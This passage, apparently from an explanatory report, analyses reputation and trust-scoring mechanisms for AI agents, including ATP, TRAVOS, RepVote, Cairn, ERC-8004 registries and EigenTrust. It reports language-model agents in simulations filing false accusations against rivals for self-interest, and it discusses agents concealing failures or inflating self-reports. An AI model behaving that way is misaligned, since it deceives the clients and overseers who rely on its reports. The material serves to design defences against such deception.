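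The replacement that Škorić and colleagues propose multiplies the number of reports by a factor that depends on trust in the source, so the order no longer matters. That makes sense for chocolate experiments, because a second day of honest work adds some evidence even if Bob is a mediocre scientist. But multiplying each report by a constant is the fraction rule, which gives B a score of 0.99 again when applied to self-reports. The dependence on order that they removed protects the purchasing agent when the source can produce as many reports as it likes.

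### The Agent Trust Protocol's 0.7 multiplier

SyncTek's *Agent Trust Protocol (ATP) Specification* (2026) explicitly penalizes self-reports. ATP is a draft format for signed certificates of how well an agent performs. SyncTek published version 0.2.1 in February and, according to its project overview, *Agent Trust Protocol* (2026), submitted ATP to the US standards agency NIST in March.

An ATP certificate gives an agent a trust score from 0 to 100, which is a weighted sum of four profiles: quality (35%), security (30%), operations (20%) and governance (15%). If the agent attests to a claim itself, the claim gets a "0.7x weight multiplier". A profile whose proof fails verification also counts as self-attested.

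The 0.7 multiplier lowers the score itself, although the word "weight" suggests a discount on evidence. A perfect agent that certified all four profiles itself therefore gets 70. If 0.7 were an evidence weight, the formula would divide by the total reduced weight, which would cancel the 0.7 and leave the agent's score at 100, but the draft describes no such division. It also caps the bonuses for outside attestation at a "1.0 final score", which makes sense only if the multipliers apply to scores. The certificate has no separate value for uncertainty.

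As a result, an agent that gives itself 90 gets 63, the same as an agent that a registered issuer measured at 63. The purchasing agent has good evidence that the second agent is mediocre and very little evidence about the first, but it can tell the two apart only by looking up who attested to each profile. An agent that gives itself 50 gets 35 and falls from the Bronze tier to Unrated, although it had little reason to invent such a low score.

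The bonuses have the reverse problem. A profile from an issuer in the "enterprise" class gets a multiplier of 1.5, so a measured score of 67 would become a perfect 100. A more reliable source should instead make the purchasing agent more confident that the score is 67. The draft limits this inflation by setting minimum results for each tier, such as a 95% test pass rate for Gold.

ATP's formula uses rates instead of counts, so it isn't vulnerable to B's thousand claims. But it also doesn't adjust for the amount of evidence behind each rate. For example, the draft's sample certificate reports one pass rate from 412 tests and another from only four simulated scenarios.

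Without a measure of uncertainty, ATP can't update a score sensibly either. Suppose two agents each score 0.5, one because it has no record and the other because it succeeded in 50 of 100 jobs. One more success should raise the first to 0.67 and barely change the second. *A Difficulty in Trust Modelling* proves that a model keeping only the score can't combine evidence consistently unless agents have at most two possible patterns of behaviour. It also argues that adding uncertainty isn't enough for a perfect model once sources report second-hand, so subjective logic doesn't fully solve the problem.

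A separate rule in ATP gives better protection than the multiplier. An agent may certify itself for the Bronze and Silver tiers but not for Gold or Platinum, so self-reports can't raise it above Silver, however good they are. This cap is still generous, because an agent that gives itself 86 or more reaches the Silver score range, and one of SyncTek's sample policies accepts any agent rated Silver or higher.

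### Should admitted failures count in full?

Claims of success and admissions of failure have very different effects in the likelihood calculation. If an agent never reports a success as a failure, any failure it admits is certain to be real. The *AgentSWE* logs contradicted no admission of failure, which is consistent with this.

Even if reports can be wrong in both directions, a single admission of failure still carries some weight among many claims of success. *A Bayesian baseline for belief in uncommon events* (2016) calculates the probability of a rare event when one testimony supports it and many others describe common events. As the number of other testimonies grows, the probability approaches 0.5 instead of zero, because those testimonies make the rare event and false testimony less likely at about the same rate.

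A system that capped claims of success but counted admitted failures in full would punish honest agents severely. Suppose an agent has succeeded in 90 of 100 jobs, and there are no independent reports about it. It can report all 100 results truthfully and have its 10 failures counted in full, or claim 100 successes and have no failures counted.

| Rule | Score if it reports truthfully | Score if it hides its failures |
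|---|---|---|
| Exclude all self-reports | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Cap successes at one observation, count failures in full | 0.15 | 0.67 |
| Cap all self-reports together at one observation | 0.63 | 0.67 |
| Count everything in full | 0.89 | 0.99 |

Under the mixed rule, a good agent that reports truthfully scores 0.15, because the formula counts its ten real failures in full but shrinks its ninety real successes to one. An admission of failure is reliable evidence about that job, but counting admissions in full while shrinking the successes distorts the agent's overall record. A joint cap keeps successes and failures in proportion, so honesty lowers the agent's score by only about 0.03.

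ATP also penalizes admissions. A single incident in the last 30 days takes 20 points off the security profile and forfeits another 20 in the operations profile, which lowers the total score by 10. An agent would fall from 87, in the Gold range, to 77, in the Silver range. The deduction is the same whether the operator reported the incident or an outside monitor caught it. Jøsang and Ismail noted that negative feedback is hard to obtain even from customers, and an agent that loses its tier by reporting an incident has far more reason than a customer to stay silent.

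In the population where 10% of agents always claim success, admitting a failure would raise an agent's expected quality. An agent that claims ten successes has an expected quality of 0.69. One that reports nine successes and one failure can't be a liar, because liars in that model never admit failure, so its reports count in full and its expected quality is 0.83. But if a real system rewarded admissions this way, liars would confess to one small failure. A confession should therefore earn an agent more credit only if independent checks also confirm its claims of success.

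A system can also increase the penalty for concealment. If clients discover one hidden failure in five, the penalty for a discovered failure has to be more than five times the penalty for an admitted one before an agent is better off admitting it. In security auditing, clients may discover only one missed flaw in fifty, so the penalty would have to be more than fifty times as large. It would fall hardest on agents that didn't report a flaw because they didn't know they had missed it. For this kind of work, a small penalty for admissions is more practical than a huge one for concealment, and the client still gets the main benefit of an admission, which is the chance to have somebody check the code again.

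## Learning which reporters to believe

When a client has an audit rechecked, the result is also evidence about whoever reported on the audit. A relying agent that keeps these results can estimate how often each reporter disguises its failures, instead of guessing a rate for agents in general. It can then give each reporter its own weight, rather than using one weight for all self-reports and another for all client reviews. A reporter's weight rises when its statements turn out to be true and falls when they don't.

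### Comparing opinions with outcomes

*TRAVOS* (Teacy, Patel and colleagues, 2006) proposed an early method of this kind. A reporter passes on counts, such as 16 successful jobs and 2 failures for an audit agent. The Beta formula converts these counts into a predicted success rate of 0.85. The relying agent divides the range of possible predictions into bins, for example five bins of width 0.2, and this prediction falls in the top one. The relying agent then looks up every earlier case in which it dealt with an agent after the same reporter's opinion had put that agent in the top bin.

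If nine of ten such dealings succeeded, the Beta model gives a 68% chance that the true success rate after this reporter's top-bin opinions is between 0.8 and 1. TRAVOS uses that probability as the reporter's accuracy.

The relying agent then shrinks the opinion towards the uniform prior, which represents knowing nothing. At an accuracy of 0.68, the adjusted mean is 68% of the way from the prior's 0.5 to the opinion's 0.85, and the adjusted standard deviation is 68% of the way from the prior's 0.29 to the opinion's 0.08. The agent then converts the result back into counts and adds them to its other evidence.

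| What followed this reporter's similar opinions | Accuracy | What its 18 reports now count as | Score from this opinion alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 0.20 | 1.0 report | 0.57 |
| 9 of 10 dealings succeeded | 0.68 | 6.1 reports | 0.74 |
| 5 of 10 dealings succeeded | 0.01 | 0.05 reports | 0.50 |

An unknown reporter starts with an accuracy of 0.20 because the uniform prior puts a fifth of the probability in each bin. Adjusting the standard deviation also limits what a reporter can gain by inflating its counts, which Teacy and colleagues wanted to prevent. At an accuracy of 0.5, even a million claimed successes count as no more than five successes and one failure. At 0.9, the cap is 54 reports. TRAVOS therefore limits a reporter's total weight, but unlike a fixed cap on self-reports, its cap rises as the reporter proves accurate.

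Teacy and colleagues tested TRAVOS on 101 simulated providers, with success rates spread evenly from 0 to 1, and 20 reporters. Lying reporters inverted their opinions, so that 0.8 became 0.2. The rival method was a version of the Beta reputation system that discards opinions far from the average. When half the reporters lied, TRAVOS was more accurate than always guessing 0.5, and its errors shrank as the relying agent saw more outcomes for each reporter. The rival's errors stayed the same because it doesn't learn from outcomes. When all 20 reporters lied, both methods did worse than always guessing 0.5, though TRAVOS had smaller errors than the rival. The rival had a small advantage only when every reporter was noisy but unbiased and the relying agent had seen fewer than ten outcomes for each.

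An agent needs a fair amount of experience to learn which reporters to believe. When half the reporters lied and the relying agent had seen ten outcomes for each, adding their opinions to its own experience temporarily made its estimates worse than using its experience alone. The problem disappeared at 20 outcomes, but in an open market many purchasing agents will never see that many from one reporter. Teacy and colleagues also assumed that behaviour doesn't change over time, so a reporter could be accurate about small jobs until the relying agent trusted its opinions, then lie about a large one.

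The reporter can be the same agent that the report is about. A purchasing agent could hire an audit agent ten times and compare the results with what the audit agent said about itself. But by then it would have ten observations and little need for the audit agent's claims. A reliability score for self-reports is more useful when an agent makes many statements and the relying agent can check only a few. If the relying agent checks 20 of 1,000 job reports, chosen at random, it can use the results to judge how much to believe the other 980.

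### Penalizing false reports

A reporter that is usually honest can still do damage with an occasional lie. Ye and Steinhardt (2026), in *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, designed a reliability score with this in mind. In their simulations, language-model agents compete for rewards and can accuse each other of breaking the rules. Under their mechanism, called RepVote, an accuser with *v* confirmed accusations and *f* rejected ones has this reliability:

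reliability = (2 + *v*) / (3 + *v* + *f*)

Reliability here follows the Beta formula with a more generous starting point, Beta(2,1), so a new agent begins at 2/3. Each accusation adds the accuser's reliability to the accused agent's suspicion score. When that score reaches 2/3, a small language model checks what the accused agent did, and the result updates the reliability of every agent whose accusation contributed. A new agent can therefore trigger a check with its first accusation. If the checker rejects that accusation, the agent's reliability drops to 1/2, and its next accusation can't trigger a check alone.

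An agent can exploit this rule by filing one false accusation for every two true ones, which keeps its score at exactly 2/3. Ye and Steinhardt therefore considered two heavier penalties. One counts every false report as 3. The other, which they call EscRepVote, raises the penalty each time, so the first false report counts as 3, the second as 6 and the third as 9. The table applies the three formulas to a reporter that is right half the time.

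| Checked reports, half of them false | RepVote | Fixed penalty factor of 3 | EscRepVote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| 20 | 0.52 | 0.28 | 0.07 |
| 200 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.01 |

With the fixed penalty, this reporter's reliability settles at 0.25, while under EscRepVote it keeps falling towards zero. A patient liar sending 300 reports could include 100 false ones under RepVote without its reliability dropping below 2/3, but only 42 under the fixed penalty and 9 under EscRepVote.

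The growing penalty has a drawback that Ye and Steinhardt don't discuss. Their proof that reliability falls to zero applies to any constant share of false reports, however small, so even a careful reporter that makes occasional errors would eventually be treated as unreliable. A reporter that is wrong 2% of the time would have a reliability of 0.61 after 1,000 checked reports and 0.14 after 10,000. True reports that the checker wrongly rejects have the same effect. A system that runs for years would need to let old errors expire.

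#### What the simulations found

Ye and Steinhardt ran three simulated settings for 15 rounds each: marketing on social media, competing chatbot services, and fishing boats that share a lake. Half the agents in each were "bad". Some of these had been trained on unrelated harmful data, such as insecure code, and others had prompts telling them to win at all costs, with or without hints to abuse the reporting system. An agent earned nothing more after the mechanism removed it.

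The bad agents trained on unrelated data filed many false accusations in the marketing and chatbot settings without being told to. In the fishing setting, their accusations were mostly accurate. Ye and Steinhardt attribute the difference to self-interest, since a marketing agent benefits from removing any competitor, while a fishing boat benefits most from removing boats that really are overfishing. The same kind of agent can therefore be truthful or not depending on what it gains from a statement, so reliability measured on one type of claim may not carry over to another.

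Three kinds of bad prompt and one kind of bad training were each tested in three settings, for 12 combinations. The scores below measure how well each rule removed violators while sparing innocent agents, compared with removing agents at random, which scores 1.

| Rule | What happens after an accusation | Lowest of 12 scores | Highest of 12 scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | The accused agent is out at once | 0.74 | 3.14 |
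| Checked | A small model checks every accusation | 0.92 | 5.07 |
| Backfire | As Checked, but a rejected accusation removes the accuser | 0.72 | 6.83 |
| RepVote | Reliability decides when to check | 1.25 | 7.65 |
| EscRepVote | As RepVote, with growing penalties | 1.77 | 4.47 |

Backfire did very well against agents explicitly told to lie, because they accused others constantly and got themselves removed. It did worse than chance in the chatbot setting with the trained bad agents, because it also removes honest agents after a single mistake by the agent or the checker. EscRepVote ranked first or second in 11 of the 12 combinations, and in eight of them it used less checking than the rule that checks every accusation.

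The exact scores are less certain. When Ye and Steinhardt repeated nine of the combinations with four runs each instead of eight, EscRepVote's score under the same settings changed from 2.76 to 3.40 in one case and from 3.93 to 3.13 in another. Several of its leads over RepVote are smaller than these changes. A language model also decided which agents had really broken the rules, and it agreed with a stronger model on 81% to 89% of agents.

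#### From accusations to self-reports

In RepVote, agents report on other agents, and the experiments didn't test it on self-reports, but its arithmetic is easy to apply to them. A purchasing agent could give the audit agent a reliability score, raise the score when a check confirms a claimed success, and lower it three times as fast when a check contradicts one.

Other parts of the design fit less well. RepVote uses reliability to decide which accusations to check, and it removes no agent without a check. A purchasing agent would mostly use reliability to decide how much the *unchecked* claims should count. RepVote can also pool suspicions when several agents accuse the same violator, but only the audit agent reports on its night's work. A starting reliability of 2/3 is also high for an agent describing itself, though it does little harm in RepVote, where it only leads to a check of the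 agent's accusation.

### Ratings that fade

Cairn, a shared rating service for software agents and the tools they use, instead has raters judge how good their own evidence is. In *Reputation as Community Memory for the Agentic Web*, Chard, Ellerm and colleagues (2026) describe a loop in which an agent checks a tool's or another agent's score before using it, then submits a rating from 0 to 1. The rating can include a written reason, measurements and a list of failures. The rater records its judgment of the evidence as a weight, chosen by a shared guide: 1.0 after using something and 0.5 after only inspecting it.

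Cairn combines the ratings with the Beta formula and makes two adjustments. All evidence loses half its weight every three days. It also pulls scores with little evidence towards 0.5, by multiplying the distance from 0.5 by *n* / (*n* + 3), where *n* is the total remaining weight of the evidence. A single worst-possible rating of a new agent therefore lowers its score only from 0.5 to 0.458.

| Time since ten perfect ratings | Evidence left | Score |
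|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 0.82 |
| 3 days | 5 | 0.72 |
| 9 days | 1.25 | 0.56 |

After nine days, Cairn would also stop recommending the agent, because it excludes anything with too little recent evidence. Making ratings lose weight quickly works well for a web service that may break tomorrow, but poorly for security audits. By the time a client discovers a missed flaw, the ratings of the agent's other audits from that period will have almost no weight.

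Chard and colleagues tested the scoring in simulations with several kinds of dishonest agent.

| Type of agent | Its work | Its ratings of others | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persistent liar | Always wrong | Truthful | Near-perfect detection, as long as clients kept using low-rated agents |
| Slanderer | Always wrong | 0 for everyone | Almost no harm to honest agents while slanderers were a minority; near half, the system misjudged nearly all of them |
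| Colluder | Right only for its own group | 1 inside the group, 0 outside | Detection worked while colluders were a minority, then collapsed |
| Camouflage | Right at first, then always wrong | Truthful | Detection in 95% of cases within the simulated period |

The persistent liars and the camouflaged agents gave wrong answers but rated others honestly, so those two results concern bad workers, not false reporters. Detection of persistent liars depended heavily on how clients chose agents. The F1 measure, which combines missed cases and false alarms on a scale from 0 to 1, was 1.00 when clients chose at random and 0.94 when they merely favoured agents with higher scores. It fell to 0.07 when clients refused to use any agent below a threshold, because nobody tested the rejected agents any more and the evidence against them stopped accumulating.

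As Chard and colleagues describe it, Cairn keeps no reliability score for each rater, so a slanderer's hundredth false rating counts as much as its first. This is why it fails suddenly when the share of dishonest raters is near half. TRAVOS could still extract useful information when half its reporters lied because it compared each one's reports with outcomes the relying agent had seen for itself. Cairn relies instead on an honest majority, which is risky where one principal can register many raters.

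### How often to check

Reliability scores need a supply of checked reports, and checks can also discourage an agent from lying in the first place. Suppose the audit agent gains *g* from a false claim that nobody checks, and loses *L* if a check exposes it. If the purchasing agent checks a random share *p* of reports, a false claim earns the audit agent on average

(1 − *p*)*g* − *pL*

An honest report brings no extra gain, so lying has no advantage once this average is zero or less, which happens when *p* is at least *g* / (*g* + *L*). With *g* set to 1, the required rates are as follows.

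| Loss if caught (*L*) | Share of reports to check |
|---|---|
| 9 | 10% |
| 4 | 20% |
| 1 | 50% |
| 0.25 | 80% |

An established audit agent that risks $9,000 of future business by lying for a $1,000 gain stays honest if clients check one report in ten. At that rate, an agent that lied in 20 reports would have an 88% chance of being caught. If an agent has only $250 to lose for the same gain, clients have to check four reports in five, so its self-reports save them very little work. New agents are usually in this position because they have no reputation to lose and can start again under another name.

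Giving self-reports less weight reduces how many need to be checked, because an agent gains less from a false one. If a lower weight cut the gain from a lie from 1 to 0.1, the system would need to check 29% of the reports from an agent with 0.25 to lose if caught, instead of 80%.

These rates assume that a check always catches a lie. If it catches only half of lies, the required rate doubles, to 20% for the agent with 9 to lose and 100% for the agent with 1 to lose. For the agent with 0.25 to lose, it would be 160%, so even checking every report would not be enough. Security auditing has this problem because second auditors miss flaws too. Making *L* very large would help, but a checker that sometimes makes mistakes would then ruin honest agents, as Backfire did.

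The checks must also be unpredictable, because an agent that knows which jobs the client will inspect can be honest about those and lie about the rest. The calculation applies only to deliberate lies, but random checks also measure how often an honest but overconfident agent's claims are wrong.

### Checking an agent's excuses against other records

A report is easier to check when other agents have already recorded the same event. *A Reputation-based Framework for Honest Provenance Reporting* (Barakat, Taylor and colleagues, 2021) uses such records to test what a service provider says about the circumstances of a job. If a delivery company blames a late delivery on a flood, the client looks for reports from other providers that worked in the same area at the same time.

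In the simulated version, the provider's report gets a reliability of 0.9 if at least half of those witnesses confirm it and 0.1 if fewer do. A provider that withholds the information gets 0.5. These values have two effects. A claimed flood reduces the weight of that day's poor rating to a tenth, so a provider with a real excuse gains by giving it. The reliability also determines how far the provider's overall score moves from a default of 0.5. If the client otherwise has full confidence in the ratings, the formula gives these scores.

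| Provider's reports | Good provider, average rating 0.9 | Weak provider, average rating 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed | 0.86 | 0.32 |
| Withheld | 0.70 | 0.40 |
| Contradicted | 0.54 | 0.48 |

A good provider does best by telling the truth, but a weak provider scores higher when witnesses contradict it, because doubt about its reports pulls its poor score up towards the default. Any method that shrinks doubtful evidence towards a middling prior, including TRAVOS, has this weakness. Barakat and colleagues recognise that weak providers gain nothing from honesty, but expect little harm because clients seldom choose a provider near the default score when better ones are available.

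Barakat and colleagues simulated 50 good providers, 50 weaker ones and 100 clients over 2,000 rounds. Each round, a disruption hit one of four delivery routes. The providers learned by trial and error whether to report truthfully, report falsely or say nothing. Filing any report cost them 0.3, and each job earned them a profit of 1. The simulation used FIRE, the reputation model of Huynh and colleagues, as its baseline and tested it with and without the new rules.

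| Scoring rule | What good providers learned to do after a disruption | What they learned to do on a normal day |
|---|---|---|
| FIRE alone | Say nothing | Say nothing |
| FIRE, with excuses reducing the weight of a rating | Report it fairly often | Say nothing |
| FIRE, with excuses and reliability both counted | Report it truthfully | Report truthfully that nothing happened |

Under FIRE alone, a report costs money and changes nothing, so it makes sense to stay silent. The weaker providers mostly stayed silent even under the full scheme. The simulation measured what providers reported, but not whether the extra honesty got clients better service.

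The scheme weakened when Barakat and colleagues added providers that always reported the opposite of the truth. Good providers stopped reporting uneventful days once these attackers exceeded 20% of the population, but kept reporting real disruptions until the attackers reached 64%, because reporting a disruption also protects the provider from a bad rating. The 64% threshold fell to about 30% when attackers coordinated their lies and were honest on other routes to keep their own scores up.

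The method works only when other agents have observed the event that an agent reports. If an audit agent blames a late report on an outage at the code-hosting company, dozens of other agents will have noticed the same outage, and the purchasing agent can compare their logs. It can't do this if the audit agent says its own server crashed, because no other agent will have observed the crash.

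## Telling independent attesters from one party with many accounts

Checking an agent's excuse against other agents' logs works only if separate parties run those agents. If twelve logs confirm the outage that the audit agent blames for a late report, they prove nothing when the security company runs all twelve accounts. Discounting self-reports has the same weakness, because a system can discount only the self-reports it recognises. In the first hiring example, a self-report had a weight of 0.05 and a client's report with a payment receipt had 0.8. Suppose the security company opens thirty client accounts, pays its own agent from each and posts thirty good reviews. If the system mistakes these accounts for independent clients, the audit agent's score rises from 79% to 95%, which is enough for payment code.

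ERC-8004 tries to prevent self-rating only by banning ratings from the addresses of an agent's owner and operators. A company can get around this ban by using a new address. Xiong and colleagues measured what the reputation registry collected under this rule.

### What the feedback records contain

The study covers every registration and feedback event on Ethereum, BNB Smart Chain (BSC) and Base from the registries' launch in early 2026 to 13 May.

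| | Ethereum | BSC | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback records | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Rated agents | 1,559 | 4,310 | 28,592 |
| Records without a payment proof or task link | 98.7% | 100.0% | 99.3% |
| Median cost of moving an agent's average past 90 | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |
| Reviewers flagged as Sybil identities | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Feedback from flagged reviewers | 41.4% | 96.3% | 92.6% |
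| Rated agents with no feedback left after its removal | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |

Reviewers can attach evidence of a real job, such as a payment reference or a task number, but the registry neither requires nor checks it. On Base, Xiong and colleagues also looked for reviewers who had paid for something but left out the proof. Only 6.2% of reviewers had ever sent the kind of digital-dollar transfer that agents commonly use, and they wrote 5.1% of the feedback. This check was generous because it counted a payment to anybody. But it missed free services and other ways of paying, so some of the remaining reviews may describe real jobs.

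Manipulation is cheap because the registry's summary function takes a plain average and the contract accepts scores as large as 10³⁸. If an agent has *n* ratings with an average of *m*, an attacker can move the average to any target *τ* with a single rating of

(*n* + 1)*τ* − *nm*

The most-rated agent in the study had 1,552 ratings that averaged 99.9. One rating of about −155,000 would bring its average down to zero.

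Limiting ratings to 0–100 blocks that attack, but the attacker can send several perfect scores instead. Raising the average of *n* ratings from *m* to *τ* takes *n*(*τ* − *m*) / (100 − *τ*) perfect scores, rounded up, so an agent with nine ratings that average 85 needs five more to reach 90. Most agents have fewer than nine ratings. Among tags that appeared to use a 0–100 scale, the median agent on each chain needed one perfect rating to reach 90, so the median cost in the table is the fee for one record. On Base, the median paid agent had received $0.70 in payments that the researchers could trace to it, 259 times the cost of the attack.

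These prices apply when someone relies on the plain average of all reviewers' scores. The standard warns against this, and its summary function requires the caller to list the reviewers to count. A stranger's perfect score can't affect a purchasing agent that lists only clients it knows. But a purchasing agent in an open market knows few of the reviewers. The standard expects reviewer-rating services to fill this gap, but Xiong and colleagues report that these have not yet emerged.

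### Grouping reviewers by who funded them

A new blockchain account usually can't post feedback until somebody sends it some of the chain's own currency to pay the fees. That first transfer stays on the public record, and Xiong and colleagues put reviewers in the same group if their first transfers came from the same account. The method also follows chains of transfers, so if account A first funded B, and B first funded C, both B and C belong to A's group. A group can span several blockchains if the same address funded reviewers on each.

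Some of the groups behaved in ways that independent customers almost never would.

| Chain | Reviewers with a common source of funds | Feedback records | What they did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethereum | 9 | 90 | Every reviewer rated the same three agents; 89% of the scores were 100 |
| BSC | 20 | 21,863 | They rated 312 agents; 73% of the scores were 70 |
| Base | 80 | 800 | Each gave a score of 100 to ten agents; 79 of the 80 accounts then did nothing more |

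The twenty reviewers on BSC wrote about three quarters of all the feedback on that chain.

A shared funder is weaker evidence without such behaviour. Exchanges often pay many customers from one account, so two strangers who bought their first tokens at the same exchange can share a first funder. Xiong and colleagues excluded smart contracts as funders, but they don't mention excluding exchanges or give an error rate. Agent platforms could cause the same problem. On Base, an account associated with the platform Nookplot received 6,975 newly registered agents and passed 6,909 of them on to different addresses. If a platform like this also sends each user a little currency for fees, the test would put thousands of unrelated users in one group.

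Such errors may matter, judging by the reviews with payment proofs. On Base, 92.6% of these reviews came from flagged reviewers, the same share as among reviews with no evidence. Xiong and colleagues conclude that a self-declared proof means little, since a reviewer can enter anything in the field. But 669 of the 770 records with payment proofs contained a code that identified an actual transfer. Of those transfers, 668 went to one marketplace's escrow contract, which holds a client's money until the job is finished. Coordinated reviewers may have paid for jobs to make their reviews look real, or the test may have flagged genuine customers of a marketplace that funds its users' accounts. The published figures can't distinguish between these explanations.

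The share of reviewers that the test flags therefore doesn't show how many are Sybil identities. Suppose 200 of 1,000 reviewers are Sybil identities and the test flags them all. If 300 of the 800 honest reviewers also share a first funder because they used the same exchange or platform, the test flags 500 reviewers in total, and 60% of them are honest.

Excluding exchanges would reduce the false alarms, but the security company could then escape detection by funding its thirty accounts through an exchange. The main test already excludes contracts, so it misses the group of 80 reviewers on Base, which got its first tokens through a contract. The researchers found that group only by tracing the contract's operator.

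The test also finds links among reviewers, which differ from links between a reviewer and the agent it rates. A company that monitors thousands of agents might post its ratings from fifty accounts. The accounts share a principal, but that principal doesn't gain from the agents' success, so the ratings would be useful if the system counted them once. Much of the flagged feedback doesn't seem to be simple self-praise. Among agents with both flagged and unflagged feedback, the flagged feedback raised the average score by a median of 11.0 points on Ethereum but lowered it by 9.1 points on BSC and 0.2 on Base.

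Removing all flagged feedback shows how heavily the records depend on reviewers with a common funder, but it is too harsh as a scoring rule. If the system instead counted each group of reviewers with a common funder as one reviewer, nearly every agent in the table's last row would keep at least one report. An agent would lose that report only if its own principal had funded the group.

### Replies and later counts

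Xiong and colleagues sent their findings to the Ethereum team that proposed the standard. They revised the paper after receiving the team's comments, but they don't say what those comments were. According to CryptoSlate, the standard is designed on the assumption that bought reviews and collusion are inevitable.

*Does ERC-8004 Form an Agent-to-Agent Trust Network?*, a separate Ethereum study, raises a different concern in its discussion, that high fees may keep much of the activity off the main network and make its data unrepresentative. Base has much lower fees and, in the data of Xiong and colleagues, forty times as much feedback, but the test flags a larger share of its reviewers. Cheaper networks therefore don't obviously have better records.

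*Most ERC-8004 reputation is manufactured*, published by TrustAgent, a company that sells agent scores, gives the only later count of Base. According to this unverified count, the registry held 374,082 records on 28 July 2026, three times the May figure, and 62 addresses had written 280,882 of them about a single agent. The count also finds 27,615 rated agents, about a thousand fewer than Xiong and colleagues found in May. This is a problem because the registry never deletes feedback, so the number of rated agents should not fall.

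TrustAgent also ran its own Sybil filter on 150 randomly chosen agents and flagged only 8.8% of their feedback. It attributes the difference between this and 92.6% to counting typical agents instead of typical records. That explanation doesn't fit the earlier data, in which 96.2% of rated agents on Base had at least one flagged review. A more likely reason is that the filter found few reviewers with a common funder because most of each group fell outside the 498-record sample.

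### How much correlated reports are worth

Since a shared funder rarely proves a shared principal, a system needs an option between counting every report in full and merging them all into one. Survey statisticians face a similar problem when they interview several members of one household. If the errors in *n* reports have a correlation of *ρ* with one another, the reports carry as much information as this many independent ones:

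*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

The formula comes from the variance of an average. If each report has variance *σ*², the average of *n* independent reports has variance *σ*²/*n*. If the errors of any two reports have a positive correlation *ρ*, the variance is *σ*²(1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)/*n*, the same as for a smaller number of independent reports.

| Correlation between errors | 10 reports are worth | 50 reports are worth | 1,000 reports are worth |
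|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 50 | 1,000 |
| 0.01 | 9.2 | 34 | 91 |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 8.5 | 9.9 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Reports with correlation *ρ* never count as more than 1/*ρ* independent reports, however many arrive. At a correlation of 0.5, fifty reports count as about two, and so do the 280,882 that TrustAgent counted for one agent. In the Beta formula, fifty good reports would normally raise an unknown agent's score from 0.5 to 0.98, but after the correction they raise it to 0.75.

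A system can apply the formula to each suspected group and add up the results. If thirty reviewers share a funder and their errors have a correlation of 0.9, they count as 1.1 reports. Adding five unrelated clients would bring the total to 6.1, compared with a raw count of 35.

The hard part is estimating *ρ*. Fifty honest clients may all praise an agent because it is excellent, so agreement alone doesn't show that their errors are correlated. To find out, the system would have to compare their reports with what somebody found when rechecking the jobs later. The security company can also make its thirty accounts look less alike by varying their scores.

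Correcting for correlation between accounts doesn't replace the discount on self-reports. At a correlation of 1, the company's thirty accounts count as one report, but that report is still the company praising its own agent, so it should get the weight of a self-report, or none.

### Starting from trusted parties

A purchasing agent can avoid some of this investigation by starting with a few parties it already trusts and counting others only if those parties vouch for them, directly or through a chain. Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina proposed a well-known version for networks in which strangers download files from one another, in *The EigenTrust Algorithm for Reputation Management in P2P Networks* (2003).

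Each account in EigenTrust divides one unit of trust among the accounts it has dealt with. It subtracts its bad experiences with each from its good ones, treats negative results as zero, and divides by the total. Call the share that account *j* gives to account *i* *c*ⱼᵢ. The algorithm then updates every account's score *t*ᵢ repeatedly until the scores settle:

new *t*ᵢ = (1 − *a*) Σⱼ *c*ⱼᵢ*t*ⱼ + *a**p*ᵢ

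The sum gives more weight to accounts that have high scores. The second term returns a fraction *a* of all trust to the starting parties in each round, and *p*ᵢ is account *i*'s share of that fraction. Kamvar and colleagues suggested using a network's founders and first users as starting parties, since they have little reason to damage the network.

The choice of starting parties matters a lot. Suppose a market has 100 accounts, 30 of which are Sybil identities that trust only one another, and the other 70 accounts trust none of them. If every account gets an equal share of the starting trust, the Sybil identities end up with 30% of the total. They get none if the starting trust goes only to chosen honest accounts.

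A single misplaced link changes that. Suppose the only starting party is an industry directory that has had equally good experiences with an honest auditor and the security company's audit agent. At first, both agents give all their trust back to the directory. Then the security company opens one Sybil account, and its two accounts give all their trust to each other. With *a* = 0.2, the scores settle as follows.

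| Account | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Directory | 0.56 | 0.29 |
| Honest auditor | 0.22 | 0.12 |
| Security company's audit agent | 0.22 | 0.33 |
| Sybil account | None | 0.26 |

The audit agent overtakes the honest auditor because trust that enters the company's two accounts circulates between them before it returns to the directory. Adding more Sybil accounts wouldn't help the company much more, because its accounts would still hold 0.59 of the total between them. That share depends on the link from the directory and on *a*. The starting party limits what the company can gain, but one fake account can still change the ranking.

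### Two paths with one owner

Other formulas follow each chain of endorsements separately and then combine the results. Larsen and Moghaddam (2026), in *NostrAgent*, describe a prototype in which one agent signs a statement that another has a certain skill, with a confidence between 0 and 1. The purchasing agent's operator chooses the starting parties, and the software looks for paths of up to four links to the agent under review. It combines them like this:

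trust = 1 − Π(1 − 0.5ᴸ*W*)

Here *L* is the number of links in a path, *W* is the product of the confidences along it, and Π multiplies the terms for all paths. The formula treats each path as an independent chance to establish trust.

Suppose the purchasing agent has full confidence in two reviewers, and both have full confidence in the audit agent. Each path has two links and is worth 0.25. Together the two paths give 1 − 0.75 × 0.75, or about 0.44. But if one company secretly owns both reviewers, the second endorsement adds no information, and the result should be no higher than 0.25.

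Larsen and Moghaddam acknowledge that the formula overestimates trust when paths overlap. For two paths that each have two links and share one of them, they calculate an error of at most 1/16. A hidden common owner produces an error of 3/16 in this example, and the software can't detect it because the two paths have no link in common.

The error grows when one party can add paths. Suppose the purchasing agent trusts only one reviewer, which belongs to the security company. That reviewer vouches for thirty Sybil accounts, and each of them vouches for the audit agent. Every path now has three links and is worth 0.125, but together the thirty paths give 1 − 0.875³⁰, or 0.98. All thirty paths depend on the purchasing agent's link to that one reviewer, which the formula values at 0.5. If the formula counted that link only once, no number of Sybil accounts could push the result above 0.5.

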